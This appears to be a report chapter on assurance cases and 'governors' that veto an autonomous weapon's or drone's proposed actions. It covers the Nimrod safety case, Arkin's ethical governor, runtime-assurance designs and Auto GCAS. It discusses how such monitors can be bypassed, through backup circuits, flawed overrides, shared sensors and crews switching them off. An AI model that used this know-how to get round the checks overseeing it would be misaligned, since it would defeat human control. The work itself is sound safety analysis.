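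Software can keep part of an assurance case current. Calinescu and colleagues built a proof-of-concept controller for an underwater vehicle whose sensors may slow down or fail during a mission. When that happens, the controller looks for a new combination of speed and sensors, verifies that it meets the requirements, and adds the result to the assurance case. If it finds no suitable combination within two seconds, the vehicle stops. The gun could similarly measure its radar's accuracy at 02:00 and hold fire if the result was poor. But such an automatic check covers only what its designers chose to measure, and would not reveal that the hospital had moved its helicopter route that afternoon.

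### How much confidence does the evidence deserve?

The five claims and their evidence form the main argument. Reviewers also need reasons to believe the evidence is good enough, and GSN keeps these in a separate confidence argument. A small solid square on the diagram marks each place that has a confidence argument. On the line between a test report and a claim, the square stands for reasons to think the report supports the claim. On the report itself, it stands for reasons to trust the report, such as the competence of the testers. It can also mark the link to a piece of context, where the confidence argument might be that a list of limits is complete.

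For example, the main argument needs only the claim that the gun did not fire outside its sector during the firing trials at the sector's edges. The confidence argument covers how the testers chose the targets, why a towed target resembles an attacking drone, and how rough the sea was. If these details were in the main argument, a reader would struggle to find the claims about the gun among the claims about the tests.

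Some engineers put numbers on confidence. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), written for the UK's defence laboratory, describes evaluating how much doubt each source adds to a judgement. Using numbers makes it easier to see how doubts can add up in a long argument. Suppose reviewers are 95 per cent confident in each of the gun's five claims, and the top claim needs all five. If the doubts are unrelated, the reviewers should be only 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent, confident that all five are true. Depending on how the doubts overlap, the figure could be from 75 to 95 per cent.

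The 95 per cent figure is still somebody's opinion. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that people can manipulate even quantitative measures of confidence to create "an illusion of rigor". An engineer who needs a better total can raise each figure by two points, and a reviewer will find it hard to object to 97 rather than 95. A reviewer can more easily dispute a statement such as "we have no recordings of unlit helicopters", and the engineers can also see from it what to do next.

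### What published patterns would add

Engineers can usually start from an argument pattern, which is a reusable template for a kind of claim, or from published guidance on what a case should cover. Three such works would each improve a different part of the gun's case.

The University of York publishes *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments* (SACE), guidance for the engineers who build a safety case and the assessors who review it. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024), which draws on SACE for trains, describes SACE as an iterative, eight-stage method in which engineers derive safety requirements by analysing the system in its environment.

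For the gun, the engineers would study the bay before the weapon. They would ask who flies over the bay at night, and might discover that a television crew films the port with a camera drone. The drone is uncrewed and may fly towards the ship inside the sector at 03:00, so the gun could shoot down a civilian aircraft while staying within every limit in its data file. This would be a defeater for the first claim, that the limits correctly state what the law requires, and someone using only the five claims would have no reason to look for it. However, SACE is meant for environments that are complex but known, and an enemy has good reason to make the bay less familiar, for instance by sending its drones along the helicopter corridor.

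The SCSC's objectives for autonomous systems work more like a checklist. The first edition, SCSC's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (2019), contains a small set of objectives about computation that its working group would expect any compelling safety argument to meet. The group has kept revising the guidance, and SCSC's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024) is intended for every industry and does not prescribe a structure for the argument. An assessor could check the finished case against the list for gaps, above all in the third claim, which depends on the classifier. The guidance is broad partly because it uses words such as "appropriate". Engineers can therefore use it as a reminder to justify an error rate, but they still have to decide which rate is acceptable for a gun near a helicopter route.

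*A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) starts from a different top claim, that using a particular system in a particular setting is ethically acceptable. The paper takes this to mean that nobody the system affects could reasonably object to its use. Four principles support the claim. The system should benefit the people it affects, do them no unjustified harm, respect their ability to live by their own reasons, and distribute benefits and risks fairly. A fifth principle, transparency, supports the other four. The paper applies the pattern to an imagined driverless taxi service in a city centre.

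The fairness principle would add the question of whether protection and risk are distributed fairly, which the gun's five claims leave out. The ship's crew receives most of the protection, while helicopter crews, their patients and anyone fishing beneath the line of fire bear much of the remaining risk. Because the captain chose the gun's limits, the distribution could be unfair even if the gun always kept within them. Considering this might lead the captain to narrow the sector or warn the fishing fleet.

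The pattern is hard to apply in a war. Porter and colleagues want the people affected to help write and check each case. Local fishing crews know better than any chart where they work at night, but the navy will not show them the gun's exact sector because the enemy could use that information. The test of reasonable objection is also much harder to use for weapons aimed at people, because an enemy soldier has a strong reason to object to being shot even when the law of armed conflict may permit the attack. The gun partly avoids this difficulty because its targets are uncrewed. Porter and colleagues intend the pattern to support human deliberation and rule out turning it into an algorithm, so it could not serve as the gun's governor.

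### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230, a maritime reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Helmand province in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in an area that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. The design had placed fuel close to hot pipes for decades, and the fleet had a history of leaks.

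The aircraft also had a safety case, finished about eighteen months earlier. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry into the wider causes of the loss, found that the case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. The inquiry called it "riddled with errors" and found that it "missed the key dangers" (quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance*, London Review of Books). The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for thirty years.

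Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, described how this happened in a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). He said that the original manufacturers wrote the safety case, that nobody at the Nimrod's home base took part, and that very few people there knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation, although the manufacturers had not properly dealt with 40 per cent of the risks, including the one that destroyed XV230.

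The main criticism of assurance cases is that they can become paperwork that people write to confirm a conclusion they already hold. Haddon-Cave found that military safety cases in general were written to argue that a platform was safe rather than to find out what might make it unsafe. GSN can encourage this habit, because people start a diagram by writing the conclusion in the top box. Haddon-Cave had seen diagrams yards long and warned of "a false comfort in complexity". The Nimrod safety case had a precedent on the railways, where the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove crash heard that auditors of safety cases chased paper trails rather than checking what was happening on the ground.

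The gun's engineers would face the same temptation. Automatic guns have defended ships for decades, so people could easily assume that this one will stay within its limits anyway. Haddon-Cave also passed on a list of traps from Tim Kelly, a York researcher who helped to develop GSN. One is a box stating that all identified hazards have "been acceptably mitigated", which cites a much messier log. The gun's case could include a similar box stating that "the governor's information is good enough", while the unlit helicopters remain an open entry in an appendix.

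In the same speech, Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" if people use them properly, and the inquiry recommended that the Ministry of Defence keep them but bring them in-house, shorten them and rename them "risk cases". Kelly and a York colleague, John McDermid, similarly advised people writing safety cases to argue that "the risks are controlled" rather than that the system is safe. The inquiry also wanted the people who operate and maintain equipment to have a major role in writing the cases. A gunner who has watched a ship swing at anchor, for example, might notice the mistake about bearings long before a consultant did.

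### Do recorded doubts and outside challenge help?

Engineers have since tried to make it harder to write a case that only confirms what its authors believe. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for a stricter kind of assurance case, calls for a systematic search for defeaters and for counter-cases that argue against the claim. It reports that existing methods have worked well for traditional systems but poorly for autonomous systems that use machine learning. In 2021, the SCSC added symbols for challenges and defeated claims to GSN.

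A record of defeaters helps only if the objections are serious. The gun's engineers could list "the gun might fire while its power is disconnected", refute it in a sentence and appear more thorough. *Defeater Cards* calls such entries "confidence-inflating" and proposes a fixed form for recording each defeater. The form records the reason for raising or dismissing the defeater, the assumptions behind that judgement, and how the defeater would weaken the argument if it were sound. A later reviewer can then see why the engineers dismissed the objection about unlit helicopters, and reconsider it if the hospital buys older aircraft.

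Recording every objection, reply and assumption also conflicts with the lessons of the Nimrod. Haddon-Cave wanted short cases that busy people would read, and a full record could again hide an important risk. The engineers would have to rank the defeaters, investigate the most serious first and keep the trivial ones out of the main document.

Independent challenge also helps with this problem, because the people who write a case are badly placed to notice what they have taken for granted. Another of Kelly's traps is an imbalance of skills, where a project has people who can write a case but nobody who can criticise it. ONR, the UK's nuclear regulator, now includes the Nimrod shortcomings and Kelly's traps in its guide for inspectors. For the gun, useful critics would include a rescue pilot and an officer who attacks ships with drones, and they would need access to the trials data as well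 as the diagram. Who has the authority to reject the case is a separate matter.

There is little evidence that either remedy works. Much of the support for them comes from reasoning about human bias and from past failures like the Nimrod. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* lists confirmation bias and poor handling of uncertainty among researchers' criticisms, and gathers the views of practitioners. Those views can show what engineers find useful, but an engineer who wrote a bad case may be satisfied with it. *Safety Cases*, a review of the evidence for the method, raises more basic questions: which needs a safety case should meet, how writing one is supposed to meet them, and which research methods could show whether it does.

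A fairly easy experiment would give part of the answer. Researchers could plant known mistakes in copies of the gun's case, such as the wrong kind of bearing and the shared processor. They could give one group of reviewers the case alone and another group the same case with a form for recording defeaters, then count how many mistakes each group found. This would show whether the form helps reviewers find more mistakes, but not whether better reviews improve the weapon's conduct.

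## What is a conduct governor, and how does it differ from a controller?

The assurance case for the warship's gun depends on a conduct governor that blocks every shot outside the gun's limits. The nearest established term is "ethical governor", the name Ronald Arkin's robotics laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology gave to a component that restrains an armed robot. The word "governor" comes from James Watt's governor, which kept steam engines within safe bounds. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes a governor more generally as an additional component that assesses a system's options and removes all but the most ethical.

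### Choosing an action and checking it

A controller compares the available actions and picks the one that best serves the mission. A governor, which has no mission goal, checks only whether the limits permit the action the controller proposes.

Let s be the state of the weapon and its surroundings, u the action the controller proposes, and P(s) the set of actions that the limits permit in that state. The governor follows one rule:

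- if u is in P(s), pass u to the weapon;
- otherwise, issue the fallback action.

For the gun, s includes the time, the ship's heading and the positions of nearby aircraft, and u is a shot at one aircraft on one bearing. At 04:59 the controller proposes to fire at an incoming drone on a bearing of 108 degrees. The bearing is inside the permitted sector and the line of fire is clear of the helicopter corridor, so the governor passes the shot. At 05:01 the controller proposes the same shot at a second drone, and the governor holds fire because the captain's permission ended at 05:00. The value the controller assigns to either drone makes no difference, because the rule contains no term for the value of a target.

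Engineers could instead put the limits inside the controller by subtracting points for forbidden actions. The controller could then break a limit if doing so gained more points than it lost. If destroying a drone earns 10 points and firing into the corridor loses 8, the controller fires into the corridor. A penalty of 1,000 points would prevent that, but the result would still depend on the controller's own estimate of where the shells will go, and a reviewer would have to find that estimate among everything else the controller computes.

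The fallback action must also be in P(s). Holding fire always meets this condition for the gun. A missile already in flight cannot simply do nothing, so its engineers have to find a safe alternative and leave enough time to carry it out.

### Inside the ethical governor

*An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes a prototype governor funded by the US Army Research Office. The governor sits between the software that chooses the robot's behaviour and the hardware that carries it out. Any proposal to use lethal force has to pass through it. The team designed it this way to force a separate check before the robot fires.

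Each time the governor receives a proposed action, it first gathers evidence. The robot's perception software labels each possible target, for example as a combatant or a non-combatant, and attaches a measure of certainty. Planners set the minimum certainty for each class before the mission. The governor combines these labels with the proposed action, the mission boundaries and any outside intelligence to produce a new set of simple statements, such as "the target is within a kill zone" (an area where the commander allows attacks) or "the target is near a cultural landmark".

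The governor then applies two kinds of constraint: prohibitions, which forbid an attack, and obligations, which require one. Prohibitions come from the laws of war or the rules of engagement, while obligations come only from the rules of engagement. For example, the prohibition that protects cultural property applies when the robot has identified a target with enough certainty and the target is near a cultural landmark.

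The governor checks the prohibitions first, and any one that applies blocks the attack. If none applies, it checks for an obligation, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. Without one, the robot does not fire, even at a lawful target. If a target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot is designed to notify friendly forces so they can take a prisoner.

An attack that passes both checks goes to a collateral damage estimator. The estimator starts with the most effective weapon and tries each release position from which that weapon would neutralise the target. It discards positions that would break a prohibition and keeps the one with the lowest expected damage and casualties. It then compares the result with a table that limits collateral damage according to the target's military necessity. Level 1 allows none, level 2 allows low damage, levels 3 and 4 allow medium damage, and level 5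 allows high damage. If the best position would exceed the limit, the estimator tries a less effective weapon. If no weapon meets the limit, the governor blocks the attack.

The estimator therefore does more than permit or refuse; it also searches for a way to destroy the target. Destroying the target is a mission goal, so this part of the ethical governor is a controller under the distinction above. The search can reduce harm that a plain veto would allow, but it also gives reviewers more to check, including the data on each weapon's effects.

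### A funeral and a convoy

The team demonstrated the prototype in two simulations of an uncrewed aircraft armed with four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound guided bombs. They deliberately made the controller crude, so it proposed attacking every enemy it identified. The targets had a military necessity of 2.

In one simulation, an unmanned aircraft finds enemy fighters at a funeral in a cemetery inside a kill zone. The controller proposes an attack. The governor recognizes the cemetery as a cultural landmark, blocks the attack and reports the reason to the planning software. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, trace the scenario to a real event in 2006, when the US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral.

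In the other simulation, an enemy convoy stands between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a stationary taxi. No prohibition rules out the attack as a whole, and the rules of engagement require attacks on convoys. The estimator rejects a release position that would damage the hospital and finds one for a 500-pound bomb that spares both buildings but could still kill the people in the taxi. The governor permits the strike because level 2 allows low collateral damage. It would block the same strike at level 1, so whether the people in the taxi are put at risk depends on a table of values that the team invented for the demonstration.

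The team also wrote the map, the weapon data, the rules and the events. They assumed that the robot could identify targets accurately, and called this a major assumption. The simulations therefore show only that the logic gives the intended answer when its inputs are correct. Arkin and colleagues describe the research as "proof of concept only".

### Why a separate part is easier to check

If one piece of software both pursues the mission and observes the limits, assessors have to check all of it. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, call this "flattening" and argue that it makes systematic certification intractable. With a governor, engineers can argue that only permitted actions reach the weapon, whatever the controller proposes, without explaining how the controller works. They can also retrain the controller without repeating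 the governor's proofs, as long as the governor and its connections stay the same. The UK defence laboratory's safety case templates, by Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), include one for this arrangement, in which a safety monitor oversees a system that contains machine learning.

Dennis and colleagues thoroughly checked a small governor using a model checker, a tool that explores every possible run of a program. The governor chose among four abstract actions, each of which could lead to any combination of four bad outcomes: a human falls into a hole, a robot falls in, a human collides with something, or a robot does. That gives 16 combinations for each action and 16⁴, or 65,536, for all four, and the tool covered them all. The tool proved that the governor never chose an action it predicted would put the human in the hole unless it predicted the same for every alternative.

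The team also checked the governor together with a robot and two humans on a simulated grid of 25 squares. They could prove that the robot always reached its goal, but not that both humans stayed out of the hole. Although the governor had the right priorities, one human fell in with a probability of about 72 per cent, because the robot's first move took it to a corner where the hole blocked its path. A proof about the gun's governor would likewise not show whether its rule leads to good results in the bay.

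A governor is easy to check only if its rule needs simple inputs. It can enforce the gun's sector and hours with a compass, a clock and a few comparisons. To enforce "fire only at uncrewed aircraft", it also needs a classifier, and engineers cannot exhaustively check a classifier that has learned from data.

### What has to be true of the governor

Even a perfect governor does not guarantee that the weapon keeps its limits. The argument from one to the other needs four conditions.

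Every command to fire has to go through the governor. A maintenance socket or backup firing circuit that bypasses it would defeat the assurance argument, however good the proof. An operator override is a deliberate bypass. In the design by Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, an override reverses the governor's decision. Overriding a refusal requires coded messages from two authorised people, and the system reports the event to military lawyers and international authorities. One person can cancel a permission immediately. They suggest that it may be wiser not to allow refusals to be overridden, so that the system "can only err on the side of not firing".

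Because the override reverses the governor's decision, it can fire the gun when an officer means to stop it. For example, an officer might see the gun about to fire at a helicopter and press the override. If the governor has withdrawn its permission a moment earlier, the override reverses that refusal and the gun fires. The two-person rule prevents this only if the equipment treats "stop" and "release" as different commands. A stop button that can only block would avoid the problem.

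The governor must be independent of the controller, so the controller must not be able to change the governor's rules or take away the computing time it needs. The governor also has to check the action that the weapon actually takes. If the governor approves a shot on a bearing of 108 degrees and the controller then adjusts the aim to 111, the weapon fires a shot that the governor never checked. Sharing a classifier or a radar is a subtler problem, because the governor would then repeat the controller's mistakes.

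A governor needs a defined response to missing data, because the rule uses the state s but the governor has only measurements, which may fit many states. A cautious governor would permit u only if u is in P(s) for every state that fits the measurements. If the ship's compass is accurate to within five degrees, the gun's sector shrinks from 040–110 to 045–105. If the compass fails completely, no bearing is certain to be inside the sector, so the governor does not let the gun fire.

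The 2009 prototype does not attack a target if the certainty of its identification falls below a threshold. But its prohibitions could allow an attack when information is missing. An attack can go ahead when every prohibition is false, so if the map omits a cemetery and the software treats a missing statement as false, nothing blocks the attack. Engineers could close this gap by requiring positive evidence, such as a recent survey showing no protected site near the target.

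Later designers have written such defaults into their rules. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) describes a military planning system that uses a large language model and has ten written rules of engagement for guarding a checkpoint. If a person's intent is ambiguous, the system must default to "defensive monitoring", and it must justify any potentially harmful action with current sensor data. These rules are sensible, but they depend on the language model interpreting them correctly, so they offer weaker protection than a fixed check on the command to fire.

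The governor should record each proposal, the data it used, the version of the limits in force and its verdict. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a night without a forbidden shot means that the controller proposed none or that the governor blocked forty. Refusals are particularly useful because they show what the controller would have done alone. If they rise from two a night to forty after a software update, engineers can investigate before a forbidden shot gets through. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar "legal interlock" for AI agents in general, which checks machine-readable clauses before each act, works without a communications link and records its verdicts. The paper leaves the interlock's use in lethal weapons to a later paper.

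### Governors that predict consequences

The gun's sector limits where it points, but the captain also cares where the shells land. A consequence engine addresses outcomes like this by simulating each available action before the robot takes it. Alan Winfield and colleagues at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory designed one in 2014 for a robot that meets people walking towards a hole. The engine scores the outcome for each person or robot as 0 for safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the engine allows the robot's ordinary safe actions. Otherwise, it selects the actions least dangerous to the person, even if the robot has to bump into them to turn them away from the hole.

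The Bristol team tested the engine on e-pucks, small wheeled robots, with other e-pucks standing in for humans. Dennis and colleagues report that the robot diverted a single "human" on every run. With two in danger, it saved at least one in about 58 per cent of runs, including 9 per cent in which it saved both, and neither in the rest. The results depended on noise and on which "human" moved first. Similarly, a test with one helicopter near the gun might reveal little about how the system would behave with two.

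A later version of the engine ran on Nao humanoid robots. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), this version simulated only a sample of the possible actions, whereas the e-puck version simulated all of them. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) says it ran every few seconds and could interrupt the robot's plan and set new goals. Because it could set goals, the engine was partly a controller, like Arkin's damage estimator.

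For the gun, a consequence engine could predict where shells would fall if they missed, and block a shot that might reach the corridor even if its bearing is permitted. The prediction would be only as good as the simulator. The engine that Dennis and colleagues checked predicts only one action ahead, so it could approve an action that leaves the robot with only bad options.

In the US Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems*, commanders write structured orders that software can validate before an uncrewed vessel leaves. Validation can catch an order that contradicts itself, a problem that would otherwise appear during the mission, perhaps as a governor blocking every action. A related study, *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, applied the method to four naval scenarios of increasing difficulty. The programme demonstrates its ideas by replaying scenarios in simulation.

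Arkin's group has also adapted the governor for use outside warfare. In a 2017 essay for UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, Arkin describes a version for a small humanoid robot that steps in when the relationship between a Parkinson's patient and a caregiver deteriorates. Its rules come from occupational therapy manuals. Arkin judged at the time that such technology was "likely a decade or two away" from use in battle.

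### The 2026 proposals

Three designs from 2026 change different parts of the governor, and none of their tests involved a weapon.

GRACE, the design by Jahn and colleagues, has three modules. A moral module applies explicit rules to determine which kinds of action are permissible. A decision-making module, which contains the original AI, picks the most useful action of those kinds. A guard then checks that action before the system carries it out. The controller therefore receives the limits in advance, which should reduce the number of proposals the guard must reject.

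The worked example is an AI therapist whose patient writes that they are going to the park to hurt themselves. A privacy rule protects the patient's location, so the therapist does nothing. A human adviser says the system should have reported the risk, and the moral module adds a rule that outranks privacy. When the therapist later proposes a phone call, the guard can block it if the number does not belong to an emergency service. Two proof-of-concept versions exist, one for language models and one for agents that learn by trial and error, but the full evaluation has not been done yet. Learning from advice would complicate an assurance case, because every new rule changes the governor and engineers would have to check it again.

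In *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026) use a language model to estimate the probability that a robot arm's task is unsafe, given a description of the task. The governor combines this estimate with two measures of uncertainty into a risk score, and moves the arm to a safe position if the score reaches a threshold. They trained the model on written examples of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour and tested the governor on simulated task descriptions.

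The model classified about 73 per cent of examples correctly. It passed 419 of the 1,285 unacceptable ones, about a third, and wrongly flagged 324 of the 1,497 acceptable ones, about a fifth. The team calls the governor a conservative filter, but it wrongly permitted tasks more often than it wrongly blocked them. A lower threshold would catch more unsafe tasks but also block more harmless ones. The design also loses much of the benefit of separation, because a learned model that engineers cannot check case by case makes the decision.

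*Mechanical Conscience* (Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues, 2026) proposes that governors assess a whole course of behaviour, since many small deviations can add up to an unacceptable result. Its filter replaces a proposed action with the one that minimises the square of the change to the action plus a weighted penalty for any remaining violation.

A filter that weighs the size of its correction against a penalty for breaking a limit works better for steering than for firing. Suppose a gun's controller aims five degrees outside the permitted sector, and the filter minimizes the square of the correction in degrees plus a penalty of 2 for each degree still outside. Leaving the aim alone gives a total of 10, and moving it all the way back gives 25. Moving it by one degree gives 1 for the correction plus 8 for the remaining four degrees, a total of 9, which is the minimum. The filter therefore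 lets the gun fire four degrees outside its sector. A penalty of 10 per degree would bring the aim back to the edge, but the gun would then fire where there is no target. For a limit that nobody may waive, refusing the command makes more sense than adjusting it.

The team's more useful result comes from a simulation in which four agents moved towards their own goals across a shared space. The team compared versions of the filter over 200 runs.

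| What the filter considered | Time steps with a near-collision | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 18.7% | 96.4% |
| Each agent alone | 17.9% | 95.8% |
| Pairs of agents as well | 3.1% | 92.2% |
| The whole group as well | 2.4% | 91.5% |

Governing each agent alone hardly helped, because the danger came from their interaction. Similarly, two drones could each stay within their own limits while their strikes together caused excessive harm. The permitted-set rule can cover some of these combined effects if s includes the history of the mission, such as the number of strikes so far, and the actions of other weapons. That requires the weapons to share data, and an enemy can jam their communications. Batzorig and colleagues have not yet compared their filter with earlier governors or tried it on physical robots.

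### A veto is not judgement

*Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014) objects that Arkin's governor can constrain lethal responses the weapon has already generated but cannot generate lawful ones itself. The paper also warns that the governor could be a bottleneck, slowing the weapon and blocking legitimate attacks, and criticises it because it cannot learn.

The main objection is correct, and the convoy simulation illustrates it. A careful pilot might have waited to see whether the taxi would drive away. The governor searched only through weapons and release positions, so waiting was not among its options. The duty to take precautions requires attackers to look for less harmful ways to achieve their aim, and a check on one proposed action cannot do that. Engineers could add a rule that permits a strike only if no feasible alternative would cause less harm. The governor would then have to find and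 compare alternatives, which would make it nearly as complicated as the controller.

Even a good governor lets more forbidden actions through when the controller is poor. If a governor misses one forbidden action in a hundred, and the controller proposes 200 of them in a month, about two will get through. If the controller proposes ten, the expected number is 0.1. So the engineers still need evidence about the controller's judgement, and the commander still has to decide whether to use the weapon at all.

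A governor can add outer limits that hold when that judgement fails. The gun's controller may misjudge a target's importance or behave strangely after an update, but it still cannot fire at 05:01. This protection depends on the governor staying the same, so its inability to learn during a mission is an advantage. Arkin and colleagues rule out such learning because the operator has to know which constraints are in force before accepting responsibility for the mission.

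The worry that a governor will block legitimate attacks is harder to dismiss. If the governor wrongly stops the gun from firing at an incoming drone, the gun stays within its limits, but sailors may die. The captain therefore needs to know how often the governor blocks lawful shots as well as how often it allows forbidden ones. A crew that has seen it block lawful shots under attack will have a strong reason to look for a way to bypass it.

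## How does a governor block or replace an action in time?

A governor can block a gun from firing at any moment before the shot, but a drone may reach the edge of its permitted area moving too fast to stop. The governor therefore has to step in while some action would still keep the drone inside. Runtime assurance is an engineering method for determining when to step in, so that a trusted monitor can override an untrusted controller before the controller breaks a constraint.

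*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes two main designs. One switches to a simple backup controller, and the other adjusts the proposed action as little as possible. The main controller can be anything from a neural network to a human pilot.

### Room to stop

A state can satisfy a limit now and still make a breach inevitable. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles an hour. The car has not hit the wall yet, but braking can no longer prevent the crash. They therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that satisfies the limit now, from the safe set, which contains only the states from which the vehicle can keep satisfying it.

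Suppose a drone is flying straight towards the edge of its permitted area. It is d metres from the edge, its speed is v metres per second, and it can brake at up to 5 m/s². It needs v²/10 metres to stop, so it is in the safe set if v² ≤ 10d. At 40 m/s it needs 160 metres, so it can still stop in time if it is 200 metres from the edge. At 150 metres it will cross the edge even at full braking, although it has not yet broken any limit.

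The answer depends on the assumed braking rate. If the drone carries a heavier load than its software assumes and can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 200 metres to stop and does not have the 40 metres to spare. Engineers can allow for this by calculating the safe set for the weakest braking they consider possible, which makes the governor step in sooner on every flight.

Many vehicles are too complicated for anyone to write the safe set as a formula. The onboard computer can instead simulate the fallback action from the current state and check that it ends somewhere safe. A drone that can hover might end at a standstill. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its engineers might have it end by loitering in a circle. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the longer the simulated manoeuvre, the more noise can distort the prediction.

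### Switching and filtering

In the switching design, which engineers call Simplex, the monitor predicts the state that the proposed action would put the vehicle in. If that state is outside the safe set, the backup controller takes over. Suppose the drone's monitor predicts one second ahead. The drone is 200 metres from the edge, flying towards it at 40 m/s, when the controller proposes to accelerate at 5 m/s². A second later, the drone would be 157.5 metres from the edge at 45 m/s, and it would need 202.5 metres to stop. The monitor therefore rejects the proposal, and the backup controller brakes as hard as it can.

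Engineers also have to decide when the backup should return control to the main controller. An unlatched design returns it as soon as the controller's proposal is acceptable again. If this controller keeps proposing full acceleration, the drone brakes for five seconds, speeds up for one, and brakes again. This repeated switching, called chatter, can wear out equipment. A latched design keeps the backup in control until a separate condition is met, such as a fixed time passing or an operator giving approval.

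The filtering design looks for the permissible action nearest to the one the controller proposed. In its general form, it minimises the distance between the issued action u and the proposed action p, subject to the vehicle staying in a set from which it can maintain safety. For the drone, the problem is to

minimise (u − p)²

subject to −5 ≤ u ≤ 5 and −2v(5 + u) + k(10d − v²) ≥ 0.

The safety margin is 10d − v², which is zero at the edge of the safe set, and −2v(5 + u) is the rate at which it changes. The condition lets the margin shrink quickly while it is large, and more slowly as it nears zero. The engineers choose k to set how fast it may shrink.

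At 200 metres and 40 m/s, the margin is 400 and the condition becomes u ≤ 5k − 5. With k = 1, the largest allowed acceleration is zero, so the filter reduces the proposed 5 m/s² to 0 and the drone holds its speed for the moment. With k = 0.5, the filter would already brake at 2.5 m/s². With k = 2, it would allow the proposed 5 m/s² and intervene more sharply later.

The filter disrupts the mission less than the switching design because it slows the drone gradually instead of braking hard. Every answer it calculates must also meet the limit, whereas *Mechanical Conscience* uses a penalty that a large enough gain elsewhere could outweigh. But the filter takes more computing, and engineers still need a backup controller in case the calculation finds no answer. The switching design is easier to check, and ASTM, a standards body, has published a standard for its use in uncrewed aircraft.

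Hobbs and colleagues ask "who checks the checker?" and point out that a second monitor to check the first would need a third. The practical solution is a monitor simple enough for engineers to verify with proofs and exhaustive analysis.

### A record from fighter aircraft

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in an F-16 over Arizona while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

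Auto GCAS is a switching design in which a human pilot is the untrusted controller. On the F-16, its only fallback action is a roll to wings level followed by a pull-up at five times the force of gravity. The computer continuously predicts the path of that manoeuvre and starts it if the path would come within a buffer of the mapped terrain. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft will clear the ground.

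The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that the system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014 and moved to the F-35 in 2019. The laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology* gives an earlier count of 10 aircraft and 11 pilots. The system remains in service, and the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) shows a technician working on F-16 components in March 2026.

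These saves are strong evidence that a simple monitor can rescue an aircraft in real operations. They do not give a failure rate, because the count omits crashes the system failed to prevent and unnecessary pull-ups. The laboratory also estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 deaths in which a controllable aircraft flies into the ground.

The designers ranked their requirements as do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions, in that order. Hobbs and colleagues report that this ranking was critical to pilots' acceptance of the system. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. Engineers concluded from the results that an automatic recovery would not annoy pilots if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. Pilots can also choose smaller buffers for low flying, or switch the system off. One pilot told researchers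 that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch it off.

Two of these choices would be dangerous in a governor for weapons. Auto GCAS stands down if a subsystem it relies on fails, which leaves a trained pilot flying the aircraft. If a gun's governor stood down in the same way, nothing would check the controller's shots. The second choice is the off switch. A pilot who turns off Auto GCAS mainly risks their own life, while a gun crew that turns off its governor puts other people at risk.

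### When the action is a shot

A governor must finish checking a shot before the point of commitment, after which no command can stop the shot from landing. Movement is usually easier to correct, since a drone that drifts towards a boundary can still brake and turn. Suppose a gun fires half a second after the controller proposes a shot, and its mechanism cannot stop in the last tenth of a second. The governor then has 0.4 seconds to read the sensors, apply the limits and send its answer.

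Engineers also have to decide what the gun does when the governor's answer is late. If the gun fires unless the governor blocks it, an overloaded processor can let a shot go unchecked. It is safer to build a firing circuit that stays open until the governor closes it, and to make each permission expire after a fraction of a second. The gun then holds fire if the governor crashes.

Some weapons allow a later point of commitment. A loitering munition might dive at a lorry for ten seconds and be able to pull up during the first eight. A bus approaching at 10 m/s can travel 100 metres during the dive, but only 20 metres after the last chance to pull up. If the governor checks only before the dive, it has to predict where the bus will be ten seconds later. If it keeps checking until the last chance to pull up, it has to predict only two seconds ahead, and it can break off the attack if the bus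 comes too close. The munition also needs somewhere safe to go after pulling up, which raises the same problem as the drone's stopping distance.

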